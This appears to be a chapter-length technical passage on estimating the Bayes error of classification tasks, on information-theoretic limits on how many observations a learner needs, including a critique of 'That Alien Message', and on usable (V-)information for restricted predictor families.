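Another approach is to estimate the posterior probability of each label at each input and put the estimates into the definition of the Bayes error. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates a label's probability as the weighted share of the other examples that have that label. An example's weight falls with its distance from the input, following a bell-shaped curve of width σ. In a problem with one feature and two overlapping classes, the method gives 0.1426, and the true Bayes error is 0.1427.

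The result is much less reliable with many features. For n examples and d features, the error in the estimated posterior is at most

C₂σ² + C₁/(√n · σ^(d/2))

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. A wide curve mixes inputs with different posteriors, which makes the first term large, and a narrow one leaves too few voters, which makes the second large. With the best choice of σ, halving this bound takes about six times as much data when there is one feature, and 4,096 times as much when there are 20.

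A trained neural network also gives a probability for each label, but plugging these probabilities into the definition of Bayes error can give a misleading estimate. In simulations where the true Bayes error was known, *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* found that this estimate was usually too low, because the networks were overconfident. Similarly, the overconfident forecaster in the noisy XOR problem, who gives the XOR a probability of 0.99, would estimate the Bayes error at 0.01.

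Other estimators measure how far apart the classes are. For two equally common labels, let p₁(x) and p₀(x) be the probabilities of input x among examples with label 1 and label 0. Then

Bayes error = 1/2 − 1/2 · Σ max(0, p₁(x) − p₀(x))

The sum is a divergence between the two classes. It is 0 when they have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. In noisy XOR, each of the two inputs whose XOR is 1 has probability 0.45 among examples labelled 1 and 0.05 among those labelled 0. The sum is 0.8, which gives a Bayes error of 0.1.

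In *BOLT*, Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025) use this identity to derive an upper bound computable from any classifier's outputs. For two labels, the bound equals the error rate of picking each label at random with the probability the classifier gives it. It therefore has the same limitation as a test error, and they mainly use it as a loss for training classifiers.

Estimating the divergence itself takes a lot of data. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) notes that most methods count the examples inside small balls, which takes on the order of (1/ε)^d examples for balls of radius ε in d dimensions. For a radius of 0.1 and ten features, that is ten billion examples. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, so the same radius would require on the order of 10^3072.

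### Normalizing flows

Theisen and colleagues instead fit a model to the data and calculate the model's exact Bayes error. They use a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns random noise into images through reversible steps. The noise for each label comes from a Gaussian distribution with its own centre but the same spread as the others. A reversible step can stretch or squeeze the space, but it changes the density of every label at a given point by the same factor. The ratios between the labels' densities stay the same, and so does the Bayes error, so they only need to calculate the Bayes error of the Gaussians. With two equally common labels, a simple formula gives the answer. For example, centres 2.56 standard deviations apart give a Bayes error of 0.1. More labels require numerical integration, which needed too much memory for images much larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

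Widening the Gaussians raises the Bayes error, so the same flow can generate artificial datasets of any chosen difficulty. Theisen and colleagues trained a strong image classifier on artificial versions of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. With 60,000 training examples, its test error was close to the known Bayes error on the easy versions but well above it on the hard ones. Even a good model's test error can therefore be a loose upper bound on the Bayes error.

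They also estimated the Bayes error of eleven real image datasets, including the following.

| Dataset | Estimated Bayes error | Lowest model error listed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST by class (letters and digits) | 16.4% | 24.0% |

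In six of the eleven datasets, a model already had a lower error than the estimated minimum. The paper describes the estimates as well aligned with the performance of the best models, but this is hard to accept for CIFAR-10, where the estimate implies 246 mistakes per 10,000 images and the best model made about 30. The flow fitted CIFAR-10 poorly, probably because there were too few training images, and a flow that spreads the classes too widely creates overlap that the real images don't have. Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no obvious way to tell how close the flow's Bayes error is to the true one. Their ranking of datasets by difficulty has better support, because it exactly matches the ranking by model error among the six datasets that the flow fitted best.

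### Soft labels

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* proposes a method that needs no model and does not use the inputs at all. Suppose that for each of n items someone supplies a soft label c, the probability that the item belongs to class 1. The estimate for two classes is

Estimated Bayes error = average over items of min(c, 1 − c)

If the soft labels are exact, this method applies the definition of the Bayes error to a sample. With 10,000 items, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, however many features the items have. A hospital could use the method without storing any patient data, by recording only how confident its doctors were in each diagnosis.

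A variant works with confidence scores for positive cases alone, provided the overall share of positives, π, is known. If r is the probability of a positive label at each positive case, then

Bayes error = π · [1 − average over positive cases of max(0, 2 − 1/r)]

In the noisy XOR problem, r is 0.9 for nine tenths of the positive cases and 0.1 for the rest. The average is 0.8, and with π at one half the Bayes error is again 0.1.

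Exact soft labels are rare, so researchers usually ask several people to label each item and use the share who chose class 1. This makes the Bayes error estimate too low, because min(c, 1 − c) is concave and random variation in c lowers its average. Suppose the less likely label has a probability of 0.1. A single vote gives a share of 0 or 1, so the estimate is always 0. Three votes split with probability 0.27, and a split gives a minority share of 1/3, so the average estimate is 0.09. The bias is much larger for items with evenly divided votes, as marked XOR shows.

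| Votes per item | Average estimate, noisy XOR | Average estimate, marked XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| True Bayes error | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The bias disappears if someone also identifies the more probable label for each item and the estimate is the average share of votes against that label. But knowing the more probable label for every item means already having the best classifier, and with one vote per item the estimate is that classifier's test error.

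Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, work out how fast the bias shrinks. For an item whose true probability is q, with m votes, the bias is at most the smaller of

q(1 − q)/(m·|2q − 1|) and √(π/(2m))

where π is now the usual constant. The first expression falls as 1/m, but it is useless near q = 1/2, where only the slower 1/√m applies. In simulations, the bias fell approximately as 1/m for two partly overlapping classes and as 1/√m for two identical ones.

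They apply this to CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human votes for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. With the ten classes merged into two, their theory limits the bias to at most 0.00276, compared with 0.557 under the earlier theory. This calculation needs an upper limit on the Bayes error, and they use the 0.05 per cent test error of a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network. That error was measured against CIFAR-10's original labels, however, and the votes imply a higher Bayes error. With an upper limit of 1 per cent, the bias could be as large as 0.014, still about 40 times smaller than the earlier figure.

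### Soft labels that are systematically wrong

More votes don't help if the voters are systematically too cautious, or if the probabilities come from a biased language model. One remedy is calibration, which adjusts the probabilities until they match observed frequencies, so that events given a probability of 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time.

Ushio and colleagues show that calibrated soft labels can still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. In the noisy XOR problem, a forecaster who always answers "50 per cent" is perfectly calibrated, since half of the labels are 1, but the soft-label formula then gives a Bayes error of 0.5, which is too high. On average, the estimate from calibrated probabilities is never too low, but it is too high whenever items with different best guesses are given the same probability.

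Their solution needs soft labels that rank the items correctly, even if the numbers are wrong, and one ordinary label per item, drawn from the distribution of interest. The method, isotonic calibration, sorts the items by soft label and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities closest to the ordinary labels in squared error. If five sorted items have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1. The estimated Bayes error is the average of min(c, 1 − c) over the fitted probabilities c, which is 0.2 here. Five items are far too few in practice. The bound on the estimate's error shrinks only as the inverse cube root of the number of items, so halving it takes eight times as many items.

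Ushio and colleagues tested several calibration methods on simulated data, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Estimates from the uncalibrated soft labels were far too high, and calibration usually brought them down to plausible values. But one method, which sorts the items into 25 bins, put the Bayes error of Fashion-MNIST well above the test error of an ordinary network.

Nobody knows the true Bayes error of these datasets, so the researchers also used FeeBee, an evaluation method that adds random label noise and penalizes estimates that don't rise as they should. For example, flipping a tenth of the labels in noisy XOR should raise the estimate from 0.1 to 0.18. Isotonic calibration had a penalty of 0.003 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on Fashion-MNIST. Beta calibration, which fits a curve of a fixed form, had penalties of 0.024 and 0.088. Platt scaling, another fixed-form method, did about as well as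 isotonic calibration, although it has no comparable guarantee.

Both soft-label papers also study the decisions of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, to accept or reject papers. The soft label is the reviewers' average score, converted to a probability. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* puts the Bayes error between 6.8 and 9.6 per cent for each year from 2017 to 2023. These figures show how well the average score predicts the conference's decision, and someone who also read the reviews might predict it better. Ushio and colleagues describe the Bayes error here as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one, but the data don't support that reading because the labels are the actual decisions, whether or not they were right.

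### How many examples the estimators need

Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, compared estimators that use only inputs and ordinary labels. They simulated two-class problems of four shapes. The simplest had one cluster per class. The hardest was a bull's eye, with one class in both the centre and an outer shell, and the other class in a shell between them. They varied the overlap so that the true Bayes error ranged from 1 to 49 per cent, and calculated it each time from about a million simulated examples. Every combination of shape, number of features and sample size had at least 2,500 runs. They wanted the middle 95 per cent of an estimator's errors to span less than 5 percentage points.

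This target is hard to meet with small samples. With 1,000 examples per class, even the true best classifier's error rate varied by chance over a 3.6-point range.

Nearest-neighbour estimates did best overall. They used the votes of the k nearest examples, with k chosen to give the lowest error. To reach the target on all four shapes, the estimators needed at least this many examples:

| Features | Examples per class |
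|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,500 |

For the bull's eye with 12 features and 2,500 examples per class, the best estimator gave values from 7.4 points too high to 7.3 points too low. A standard density estimate did well with two features but poorly with more. On a problem with six features and several clusters per class, its typical error was 27 points, which made it useless there. A divergence estimate based on a tree of links between neighbouring examples was sometimes the best with many features, but it rarely reached the target.

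Some estimates converged to a wrong value as the sample grew. The size and direction of the error depended on the true Bayes error, the number of features and the shape of the classes, so correcting it would require knowing the Bayes error and the shape of the classes in advance. Wheat and colleagues recommend reducing the number of features first, but the estimate then applies to the reduced input, whose Bayes error is at least as high as the original's.

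### When a model beats the estimate

One reason to estimate the Bayes error is to detect mistakes in testing. If a model's test error is below the Bayes error, test examples may have leaked into its training data, or its developers may have tuned it to the test set. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two in four ways, such as animals against artifacts, and estimated the Bayes error from the CIFAR-10H votes. A Vision Transformer's test error was below the estimate all four times.

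Some CIFAR-10 test images are duplicates or near-duplicates of training images, so it was reasonable to suspect leakage. The model's error rose slightly when these images were replaced and much more on a newly collected test set, which suggests some overfitting to the original test set. In both cases, the error was still below the estimate.

The better explanation is how people produced the labels. CIFAR-10's pictures came from web searches for words such as "cat". They were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and people removed the mislabelled ones. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken pictures and had to choose among ten classes. They were often unsure about images whose original labels were not in doubt. The transformer predicted almost all of the original labels correctly from the same small pictures, so the pictures must have contained enough information. Much of the annotators' disagreement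 therefore came from the limits of human eyesight and attention, and a Bayes error estimate based on it was too high for the original labels.

The paper then scored the transformer against labels drawn at random from the votes and found an error equal to or slightly above the estimate. This shows that the model usually agrees with the majority of annotators, but it can't rule out leakage. If a share v of annotators chose the model's answer, the model's expected error on that image is 1 − v, which is never less than min(v, 1 − v). So no model could have scored below the estimate except by chance, even one that had memorized the original test labels. A similar comparison on Fashion-MNIST, with newly collected votes, gave an error of 3.85 per cent for an ordinary network and an estimated Bayes error of 3.48 per cent.

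Whether disagreement between annotators is evidence about the Bayes error depends on what the label means. If the task is to predict what a randomly chosen person will say about a sentence, the annotators' votes are samples from the distribution being predicted. If the task is to say which animal was in front of the camera, the votes also include the annotators' mistakes. If annotators press the wrong key one time in ten, their votes imply a Bayes error of 0.1 even if every picture is clear.

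Test labels can also be cleaner than the training labels. Suppose the training data come from noisy XOR, but experts have checked the test labels and removed the noise. A correct estimate of the Bayes error from the training data is 0.1, but a model that has learned the XOR rule makes no mistakes on the test. A model can therefore be more accurate than its training labels without any leakage.

Estimator error may also explain why a model's error is lower than the estimated Bayes error, but only if it makes the estimate too high. A badly fitted flow, distant neighbours or coarse calibrated probabilities can do this. Averaging a few votes makes the estimate too low, so that bias can't explain the result, and a mismatch between the labels or a leak becomes more likely.

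An error below the limit is sound evidence of leakage when the limit is known and the test is large. In noisy XOR, the coins contain no information about which labels the noise flipped. If a model is given only the coins and has an error of 5 per cent on 10,000 new labels, it is more than 16 standard errors below the limit and must have had some other access to the labels. An error above the limit does not rule out leakage. If leaked test images cut a model's error on Fashion-MNIST from 6 per cent to 4, the error would still be above the estimated Bayes error of 3.48 per cent, and the comparison would not detect the leak.

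## How many observations a learner needs

The limits described so far apply to a forecaster who already knows the true distribution. A learner has to work it out from observations, and makes worse forecasts in the meantime. The extra loss from these worse forecasts is the KL term in the expected log loss. Its expected total over all the observations equals the information that the observations provide about the unknown distribution.

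A larger version of the noisy XOR problem shows why. The input is ten fair coins, each showing 0 or 1. The label is 1 if an odd number of coins in an unknown subset show 1, and 0 otherwise, except that noise flips the label one time in ten. Noisy XOR is the case where the subset contains two coins. There are 1,024 possible subsets, and someone who knows the right one has a log loss of 0.469 bits per label.

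Let θ stand for whatever the learner doesn't know, in this case the subset. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each value of θ and revises these probabilities after each observation. The forecast for the next label is the average of the forecasts that each value of θ would give, weighted by the current probabilities. Multiplying the learner's forecasts for n successive labels gives the probability that the learner assigned to the whole sequence at the start. The expected total log loss is therefore the entropy of the sequence. For someone who knows θ, it is the entropy of the sequence given θ. With the inputs taken as known and unrelated to θ, the difference is

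expected total excess log loss = H(Y₁…Yₙ) − H(Y₁…Yₙ|θ) = I(θ; data)

Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, a survey of forecasting without a known model, call this excess the redundancy. No other forecaster has a lower excess on average over the prior. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, divide both sides by the number of observations and build a general theory of learning on the result. They point out that each unit of information the learner gains about θ adds an equal amount of excess loss, and that the same information never adds to the loss twice.

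In the ten-coin problem, the learner's first forecast is almost always 50 per cent, which is about 0.531 bits worse than the best forecast. The excess is smaller for later labels, and its total can't exceed H(θ), which is 10 bits, however many labels the learner sees. So over 1,000 labels, the average excess is at most 0.01 bits per label.

A similar limit holds for each value of θ separately. If the learner gives the true value a prior probability w, then the probability it assigns to the observed sequence is at least w times the sequence's probability under the true value. The total excess is therefore at most log 1/w. For a subset with a prior of one in a million, that is about 20 bits. If the prior is zero, the excess has no limit.

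### The cost of a continuous parameter

A coin of unknown bias has infinitely many possible values of θ, so H(θ) gives no useful limit. The mutual information is still finite, because a finite number of tosses can't distinguish between very similar biases. After n tosses, the learner knows the bias to within roughly 1/√n and can tell apart about √n values. Identifying one of √n values takes ½·log n bits. With k parameters, the total excess is approximately

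(k/2)·log n

For one coin and 1,000 tosses, this gives 5.0 bits. The exact figure depends on the prior and the coin. If the learner starts by treating every bias as equally likely, Laplace's rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s heads in n tosses. If the first tosses are all tails, the raw frequency s/n would give heads zero probability, and the first head would then cause an infinite loss. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to extreme biases and leads to the forecast (s + ½)/(n + 1).

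| Total excess over 1,000 tosses (bits) | Uniform prior | Jeffreys' prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the prior | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Fair coin | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Coin that always lands heads | 10.0 | 5.8 |

Most of these extra bits come from the early tosses. Each doubling of the number of tosses adds about half a bit to the total, so going from 1,000 tosses to a million adds only about 5 bits.

A similar limit applies without a prior. Suppose the forecaster has no prior and wants to minimize the excess for the worst possible θ. Merhav and Feder explain that this minimum equals the largest mutual information that any prior could give, which is the redundancy-capacity theorem. Jorma Rissanen showed that the (k/2)·log n excess is also unavoidable for nearly all values of θ, not just the worst.

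The extra loss from not knowing the source depends on how many distinguishable possibilities there are, and hardly at all on how different they are. Merhav and Feder give the example of a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. The KL divergence between them is infinite, but a learner who doesn't know which coin is in use loses only 1 bit in total, on the first toss. Some classes of processes, such as all those whose statistics stay the same over time, are so broad that no learner can guarantee any particular rate of improvement.

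A small excess log loss also limits the excess error rate, because a forecaster with nearly correct probabilities rarely picks a label much worse than the best one. Merhav and Feder bound the excess error rate by a multiple of the square root of the excess log loss. For the coin with a uniform prior, the excess log loss averages 0.0044 bits per toss, so the average error rate is within 7.8 percentage points of the best possible. Merhav and Feder note that the actual gap can shrink much faster than this bound.

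### Large models

A learner can forecast well without knowing every parameter exactly. Jeon and Van Roy use this to estimate the mutual information for models where nobody can calculate it directly. Let R(ε) be the fewest bits about the parameters θ needed to forecast within ε of the best possible log loss. If the observations are independent once θ is known, then for any ε, the learner's average excess loss over T observations is at most R(ε)/T + ε and at least the smaller of R(ε)/T and ε.

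For logistic regression, a standard method of predicting a two-valued label from d features, this gives an average excess of at most

(d/2T)·[1 + ln(1 + T/4d)] nats

where a nat is 1.443 bits. With 100 features and 10,000 observations, the limit is 0.031 bits per label. For data generated by a neural network with P parameters, the bound has the same form, with P in place of d and a term for the number of layers inside the logarithm. Earlier worst-case bounds were proportional to the number of parameters times the number of layers. Jeon and Van Roy avoid the extra factor by averaging over networks drawn from a prior, which means that their result is not a guarantee for every network.

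This bound can't explain how a learner could succeed with fewer observations than parameters. Jeon and Van Roy therefore also study a network with infinitely many hidden units, in which a few units have most of the total weight. The excess is then roughly proportional to dK/T, where d is the number of inputs and K measures how widely the weight is spread across units. A learner can therefore reach a given accuracy with a finite number of observations even though the network has infinitely many parameters.

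### A minimum number of observations

Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the amount of data needed to choose between hypotheses. Let the unknown hypothesis take the place of the label, and the whole dataset take the place of the input. Suppose that M hypotheses are equally likely at the start and that each observation carries at most c bits about which is right. After n observations, the remaining entropy is at least log M − nc. Fano's inequality says that it is at most h(e) + e·log(M−1) for a learner who picks the wrong hypothesis with probability e. Together these give

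n ≥ [log M − h(e) − e·log(M−1)]/c

In the ten-coin problem, M is 1,024 and c is 0.531. For an error rate of 1 per cent, n must be at least (10 − 0.081 − 0.100)/0.531, or 18.5, so the learner needs at least 19 labelled examples. If noise flipped four labels in ten, each example would carry 0.029 bits, and the minimum would rise to about 340.

Letting the learner choose which inputs to ask about does not lower this minimum, because each answer adds at most c bits whatever the earlier answers were. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), which studies how much human comparisons reveal about people's preferences, proves a bound of this kind for a learner who chooses each question based on earlier answers. The paper uses the simpler form of Fano's inequality, which would give a minimum of 17 examples here.

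The minimum of 19 may not be enough. A learner can pick the subset whose predictions disagree with the fewest labels. A wrong subset makes a different prediction from the right one for half of all inputs, and the probability that it fits n random examples at least as well is at most 0.8ⁿ. There are 1,023 wrong subsets, so the probability that the learner picks a wrong one is at most 1,023 × 0.8ⁿ, which is below 1 per cent when n is 52. The number of random examples needed is therefore between 19 and 52.

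### Enough data but too much computation

Picking the best subset this way means testing all 1,024. With 100 coins instead of ten, 187 examples are necessary and 332 are sufficient by the same calculations, but there are about 10³⁰ subsets. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. Faster methods exist, but we can't tell how fast a method can be by counting bits.

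Memory can be the obstacle even without noise. Each noiseless example is a linear equation, and a learner can solve for the subset with only a few more equations than there are coins. The usual method stores the equations, which takes about n² bits for n coins. Ran Raz proved in 2016 that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. For 1,000 coins, that threshold is 40,000 bits. A learner with less memory can receive far more than 1,000 bits of relevant information and still be unable to identify the subset.

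Sparse principal component analysis has a different kind of gap, between the number of observations needed with unlimited computing time and the number needed by a practical method. The task is to detect whether a large set of measurements varies unusually strongly along one direction that involves only k of the d features. Trying every set of k features requires a number of observations roughly proportional to k, but with 1,000 features and k equal to 20 there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets. Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet showed in 2013 that any method with a practical running time needs roughly k² observations, provided that no fast algorithm can find a modest-sized group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random network. That assumption is widely used but unproven, whereas Raz's result doesn't depend on an unproven assumption.

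### "That Alien Message"

In the short story "That Alien Message" (2008), the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that real learners fall far short of these limits. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. Over several decades, humanity receives a few pictures of about four million bits each and works out from them much of the physics of the senders' world. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in his observations. He also claims that an ideal Bayesian reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity as curved space and time) by the third frame, though perhaps ranking it below Newton's theory.

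Counting bits does not rule out identifying a theory from three webcam frames. One bit of evidence can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so singling out one theory among 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ equally likely ones takes at least 10,000 bits. Three uncompressed frames of 640 by 480 pixels contain about 22 million. Even if a full description of the theory, the camera and the scene took a million bits, that would still be fewer than the frames contain.

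But the relevant number is the mutual information between the frames and the theory, which can be far smaller than the size of the files. A physicist writing as titotal makes this objection in a detailed reply, pointing out that a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains almost nothing useful. Successive frames also repeat each other, so once the first 20 have shown that the apple falls with constant acceleration, the 21st adds very little. Yudkowsky accepts that redundant or unrelated bits don't count, so the disagreement is about how much a webcam picture depends on the law of gravity.

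Many features of a physical law barely affect what a camera records. Under Newton's law, two apples attract each other, but titotal puts the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart at about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze exerts billions of times more force. In ten seconds with no other forces, each apple would move about a nanometre, or roughly a millionth of a pixel if the picture is a metre wide. If the camera can locate an apple to within a tenth of a pixel, the KL divergence between "apples attract" and "apples don't attract" is less than 10⁻¹⁰ bits per measurement, so one bit of evidence would take more than ten billion independent measurements. The differences between Newton's theory and Einstein's are even smaller in such a scene. Astronomers found them in the orbit of Mercury and in starlight passing close to the Sun.

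When two theories predict the same frames, observing those frames doesn't change the theories' relative probabilities from those in the prior. As titotal points out, a constant downward acceleration also fits a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or a floor that pulls on everything above it. Newtonian gravity requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, which makes it a more complicated explanation of the same pictures. The apple and the grass in titotal's illustrations were generated by graphics software that included neither theory of gravity.

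A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that general relativity is short when written in the right mathematical language, and that a reasoner who had explored enough mathematics would give it a respectable prior. This may be true, but then the theory's plausibility comes mostly from the prior rather than from the frames. Yudkowsky's standard of comparison is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that gives every computable hypothesis a prior probability, with higher probabilities for shorter hypotheses. A reasoner using this method has any computable version of general relativity among its hypotheses before it sees the first frame. Yudkowsky's claim is almost trivial if it means only that the theory is among the hypotheses. If it means that three frames would make the theory a serious contender, titotal's objections are strong, and the size of the frames does not resolve them.

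Solomonoff induction also requires unlimited computing power, and Yudkowsky presents it only as a theoretical limit. No physical machine could test 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs one by one. A real reasoner would need shortcuts, and the parity problems show that enough data doesn't guarantee that a shortcut exists. This doesn't prove that finding general relativity is equally hard, since Einstein found it with a human brain.

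Einstein had few observations to work from when he developed general relativity. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that he had too few to have found the theory from patterns in data, and that it required a leap to new axioms. In Bayesian terms, Einstein's prior must have been very informative, shaped by earlier physics and a demand for consistency. Zahavy also claims that today's language models are structurally unable to make such leaps, but this does not follow from the shortage of data.

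Some researchers have begun to study the question with language models trained only on old texts. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on material from before 1900. Given the results of experiments on light and metals, the model once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It mostly failed to produce relativity or quantum mechanics, even when given Einstein's thought experiment about a lift as a hint. One model's failure is weak evidence of what a better learner could do with the same texts. Success can also be hard to interpret, since another model, supposedly limited to knowledge from before 1930, could answer some questions about the 1950s.

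A test on simulated planets avoids the problem of leaked knowledge. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model the motions of planets in many artificial solar systems that all followed Newton's laws. According to 张, the model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. A single law was the simplest explanation for all the data.

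## Information that a restricted predictor can use

A learner with too little memory or computing time can receive all the data it needs and still predict no better than chance. Mutual information does not reflect this, because it assumes a forecaster who can apply any rule to the input. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that allows only forecasts from a chosen set of predictors. Like mutual information, it uses the logarithmic penalty and compares forecasts made with and without the input.

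They call this set the predictive family, V. Each predictor f in the family states a probability distribution for Y, either after seeing an input x or with no input. V could contain every logistic regression on ten given features, for example, or one neural network with every possible setting of its weights. The V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that the family can reach:

H_V(Y) = minimum over f in V of the average of log 1/f(y)

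H_V(Y|X) = minimum over f in V of the average of log 1/f(y|x)

If no single predictor attains the minimum, the V-entropy is the value that predictors in the family can come arbitrarily close to. V-information, or usable information, is the amount by which the input lowers the V-entropy:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

### The option to ignore the input

Xu and colleagues require every predictive family to satisfy a condition they call optional ignorance. If any predictor in the family outputs a distribution for some input, the family must also contain a predictor that outputs that same distribution for every input and when there is no input.

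Without this condition, V-information can be negative. Suppose a family has only one predictor, which gives each label a probability of 0.5 when it has no input and otherwise gives a probability of 0.9 to the label that matches coin A. In the noisy XOR problem, coin A alone is useless for predicting Y, so the average loss is 1.737 bits with the input and 1 bit without it, and the V-information is −0.737 bits. Conversely, if a family had to give label 1 a probability of 0.9 without an input but could give it 0.5 with one, an irrelevant input would seem to provide 0.737 bits.

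Under optional ignorance, any forecast that is possible without the input is still possible with it, so V-information is never negative. It is also zero when X and Y are independent. In that case, a predictor that varies its forecast with x is in effect choosing among its forecasts at random. Its average loss can't be lower than that of the best of those forecasts, which is also available without the input.

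Enlarging the family cannot raise the V-entropies, because each is then a minimum over more predictors, but V-information can rise or fall. Suppose Y is 1 with probability 0.9 and X is an exact copy of Y, so the mutual information is 0.469 bits. In a family of overconfident predictors, each predictor gives probability 0.99 to either a fixed label or the value of X. The family's V-entropy is 0.677 bits without the input and 0.014 bits with it, so the V-information is 0.663 bits, more than the mutual information. Adding a predictor that always gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 lowers the V-information to 0.454 bits.

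*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) describes usable information as smaller than mutual information for model families of limited size. This holds for any family that can output the overall label frequencies, as most machine-learning models can. H_V(Y) then equals H(Y), so V-information can't exceed mutual information, and it can't fall when the family grows.

### Mutual information and R² as special cases

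If V contains every possible predictor, one of them gives the true distribution of Y at each input. The V-entropies then equal Shannon's entropies, and V-information equals mutual information.

A much smaller family gives a familiar statistic. Let Y be a number, and let every forecast be a normal distribution whose variance is fixed at 1/2 and whose mean is a linear function of x. The penalty in nats is then

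(y − mean)² + ½ ln π

so the predictor with the lowest log loss is the one that ordinary least-squares regression finds. Without an input, the best mean is the average of Y, and the average squared error is the variance of Y. Xu and colleagues show that the V-information is

I_V(X→Y) = R² · Var(Y)

where R², the coefficient of determination, is the share of the variance of Y that the regression accounts for.

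This result depends on the units of Y. If Y is a length with a variance of 4 square metres and R² is 0.5, the V-information is 2 nats. In centimetres it is 20,000 nats, because the fixed variance makes the forecasts far too confident when the numbers are large. If the family can also choose the variance, the V-information becomes −½·log(1 − R²), which is 0.5 bits in either unit. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026), a study of forecasting from text and past values together, uses R² itself as the V-information, which amounts to rescaling Y to have a variance of 1. It measures what the text adds by how much R² rises when the text is added to a regression on the past values.

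### Noisy XOR for a linear predictor

Logistic regression on the two coins gives label 1 a probability that depends on a weighted sum:

ln(odds of label 1) = w₀ + w₁A + w₂B

For the noisy XOR problem, the odds should be 9 to 1 when the coins differ and 1 to 9 when they agree. Changing A from 0 to 1 should therefore raise the odds when B is 0 and lower them when B is 1, but A's weight, w₁, has the same sign in both cases.

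The log loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. It is a convex function of the weights, so it is at its minimum wherever its slope is zero in every direction. With zero weights the forecast is always 50 per cent, and the slope for w₁ is the average of (½ − Y)·A. This is zero because Y is equally often 0 and 1 when A is 1. The same calculation gives zero for w₂ and w₀. The V-entropy is therefore 1 bit with or without the coins, and the V-information is zero, although the mutual information is 0.531 bits.

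Now add a third feature, the product AB, which is 1 only when both coins show 1. The XOR of the coins is A + B − 2AB, so the weights can give the right odds for all four inputs:

ln(odds of label 1) = −2.197 + 4.394A + 4.394B − 8.789AB

The log loss falls to 0.469 bits, and all 0.531 bits of the mutual information become usable. A neural network with one hidden layer could use all of this information without the extra feature, because it can compute an equivalent of the product.

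Xu and colleagues describe V-information as violating the data processing inequality, whereas Zhang, Behzad and colleagues write that a useful feature doesn't violate it. Both claims can be true because the inequality applies only to Shannon information, which processing can't increase. The three features A, B and AB together have exactly the same mutual information with Y as the two coins. Processing can increase V-information, but a predictor that uses processed data is still a predictor from the original data, with the processing as its first step. Its log loss therefore can't be below H(Y|X), which is 0.469 bits here.

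Processing the input can't raise V-information if processing it and then applying any predictor in the family is equivalent to applying some predictor in the family to the original input. For example, adding the sum A + B as a feature doesn't help logistic regression, because a weighted sum of A, B and A + B is still a weighted sum of A and B. Adding the product A × B is useful because logistic regression on A and B alone can't calculate it.

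### Encryption and one-way functions

Encrypted messages are the standard example of information that is present but unusable. In RSA, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, and the encrypted text determines the message. An opponent's plans therefore have the same mutual information with the encrypted messages as with the plain ones. Xu and colleagues point out that, for a family of language-processing programs, the encrypted text has almost no V-information about the plans, and decrypting the text creates a large amount.

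The V-information in this example depends on which programs the family contains. If the opponent always uses the same key, a program with that key built in can decrypt every message quickly. The family of all fast programs includes that program, so the V-information is high for this family even though only the opponent knows which program it is. The V-information is low only if the family excludes such programs, or if the key changes so often that no fixed program can contain all the keys.

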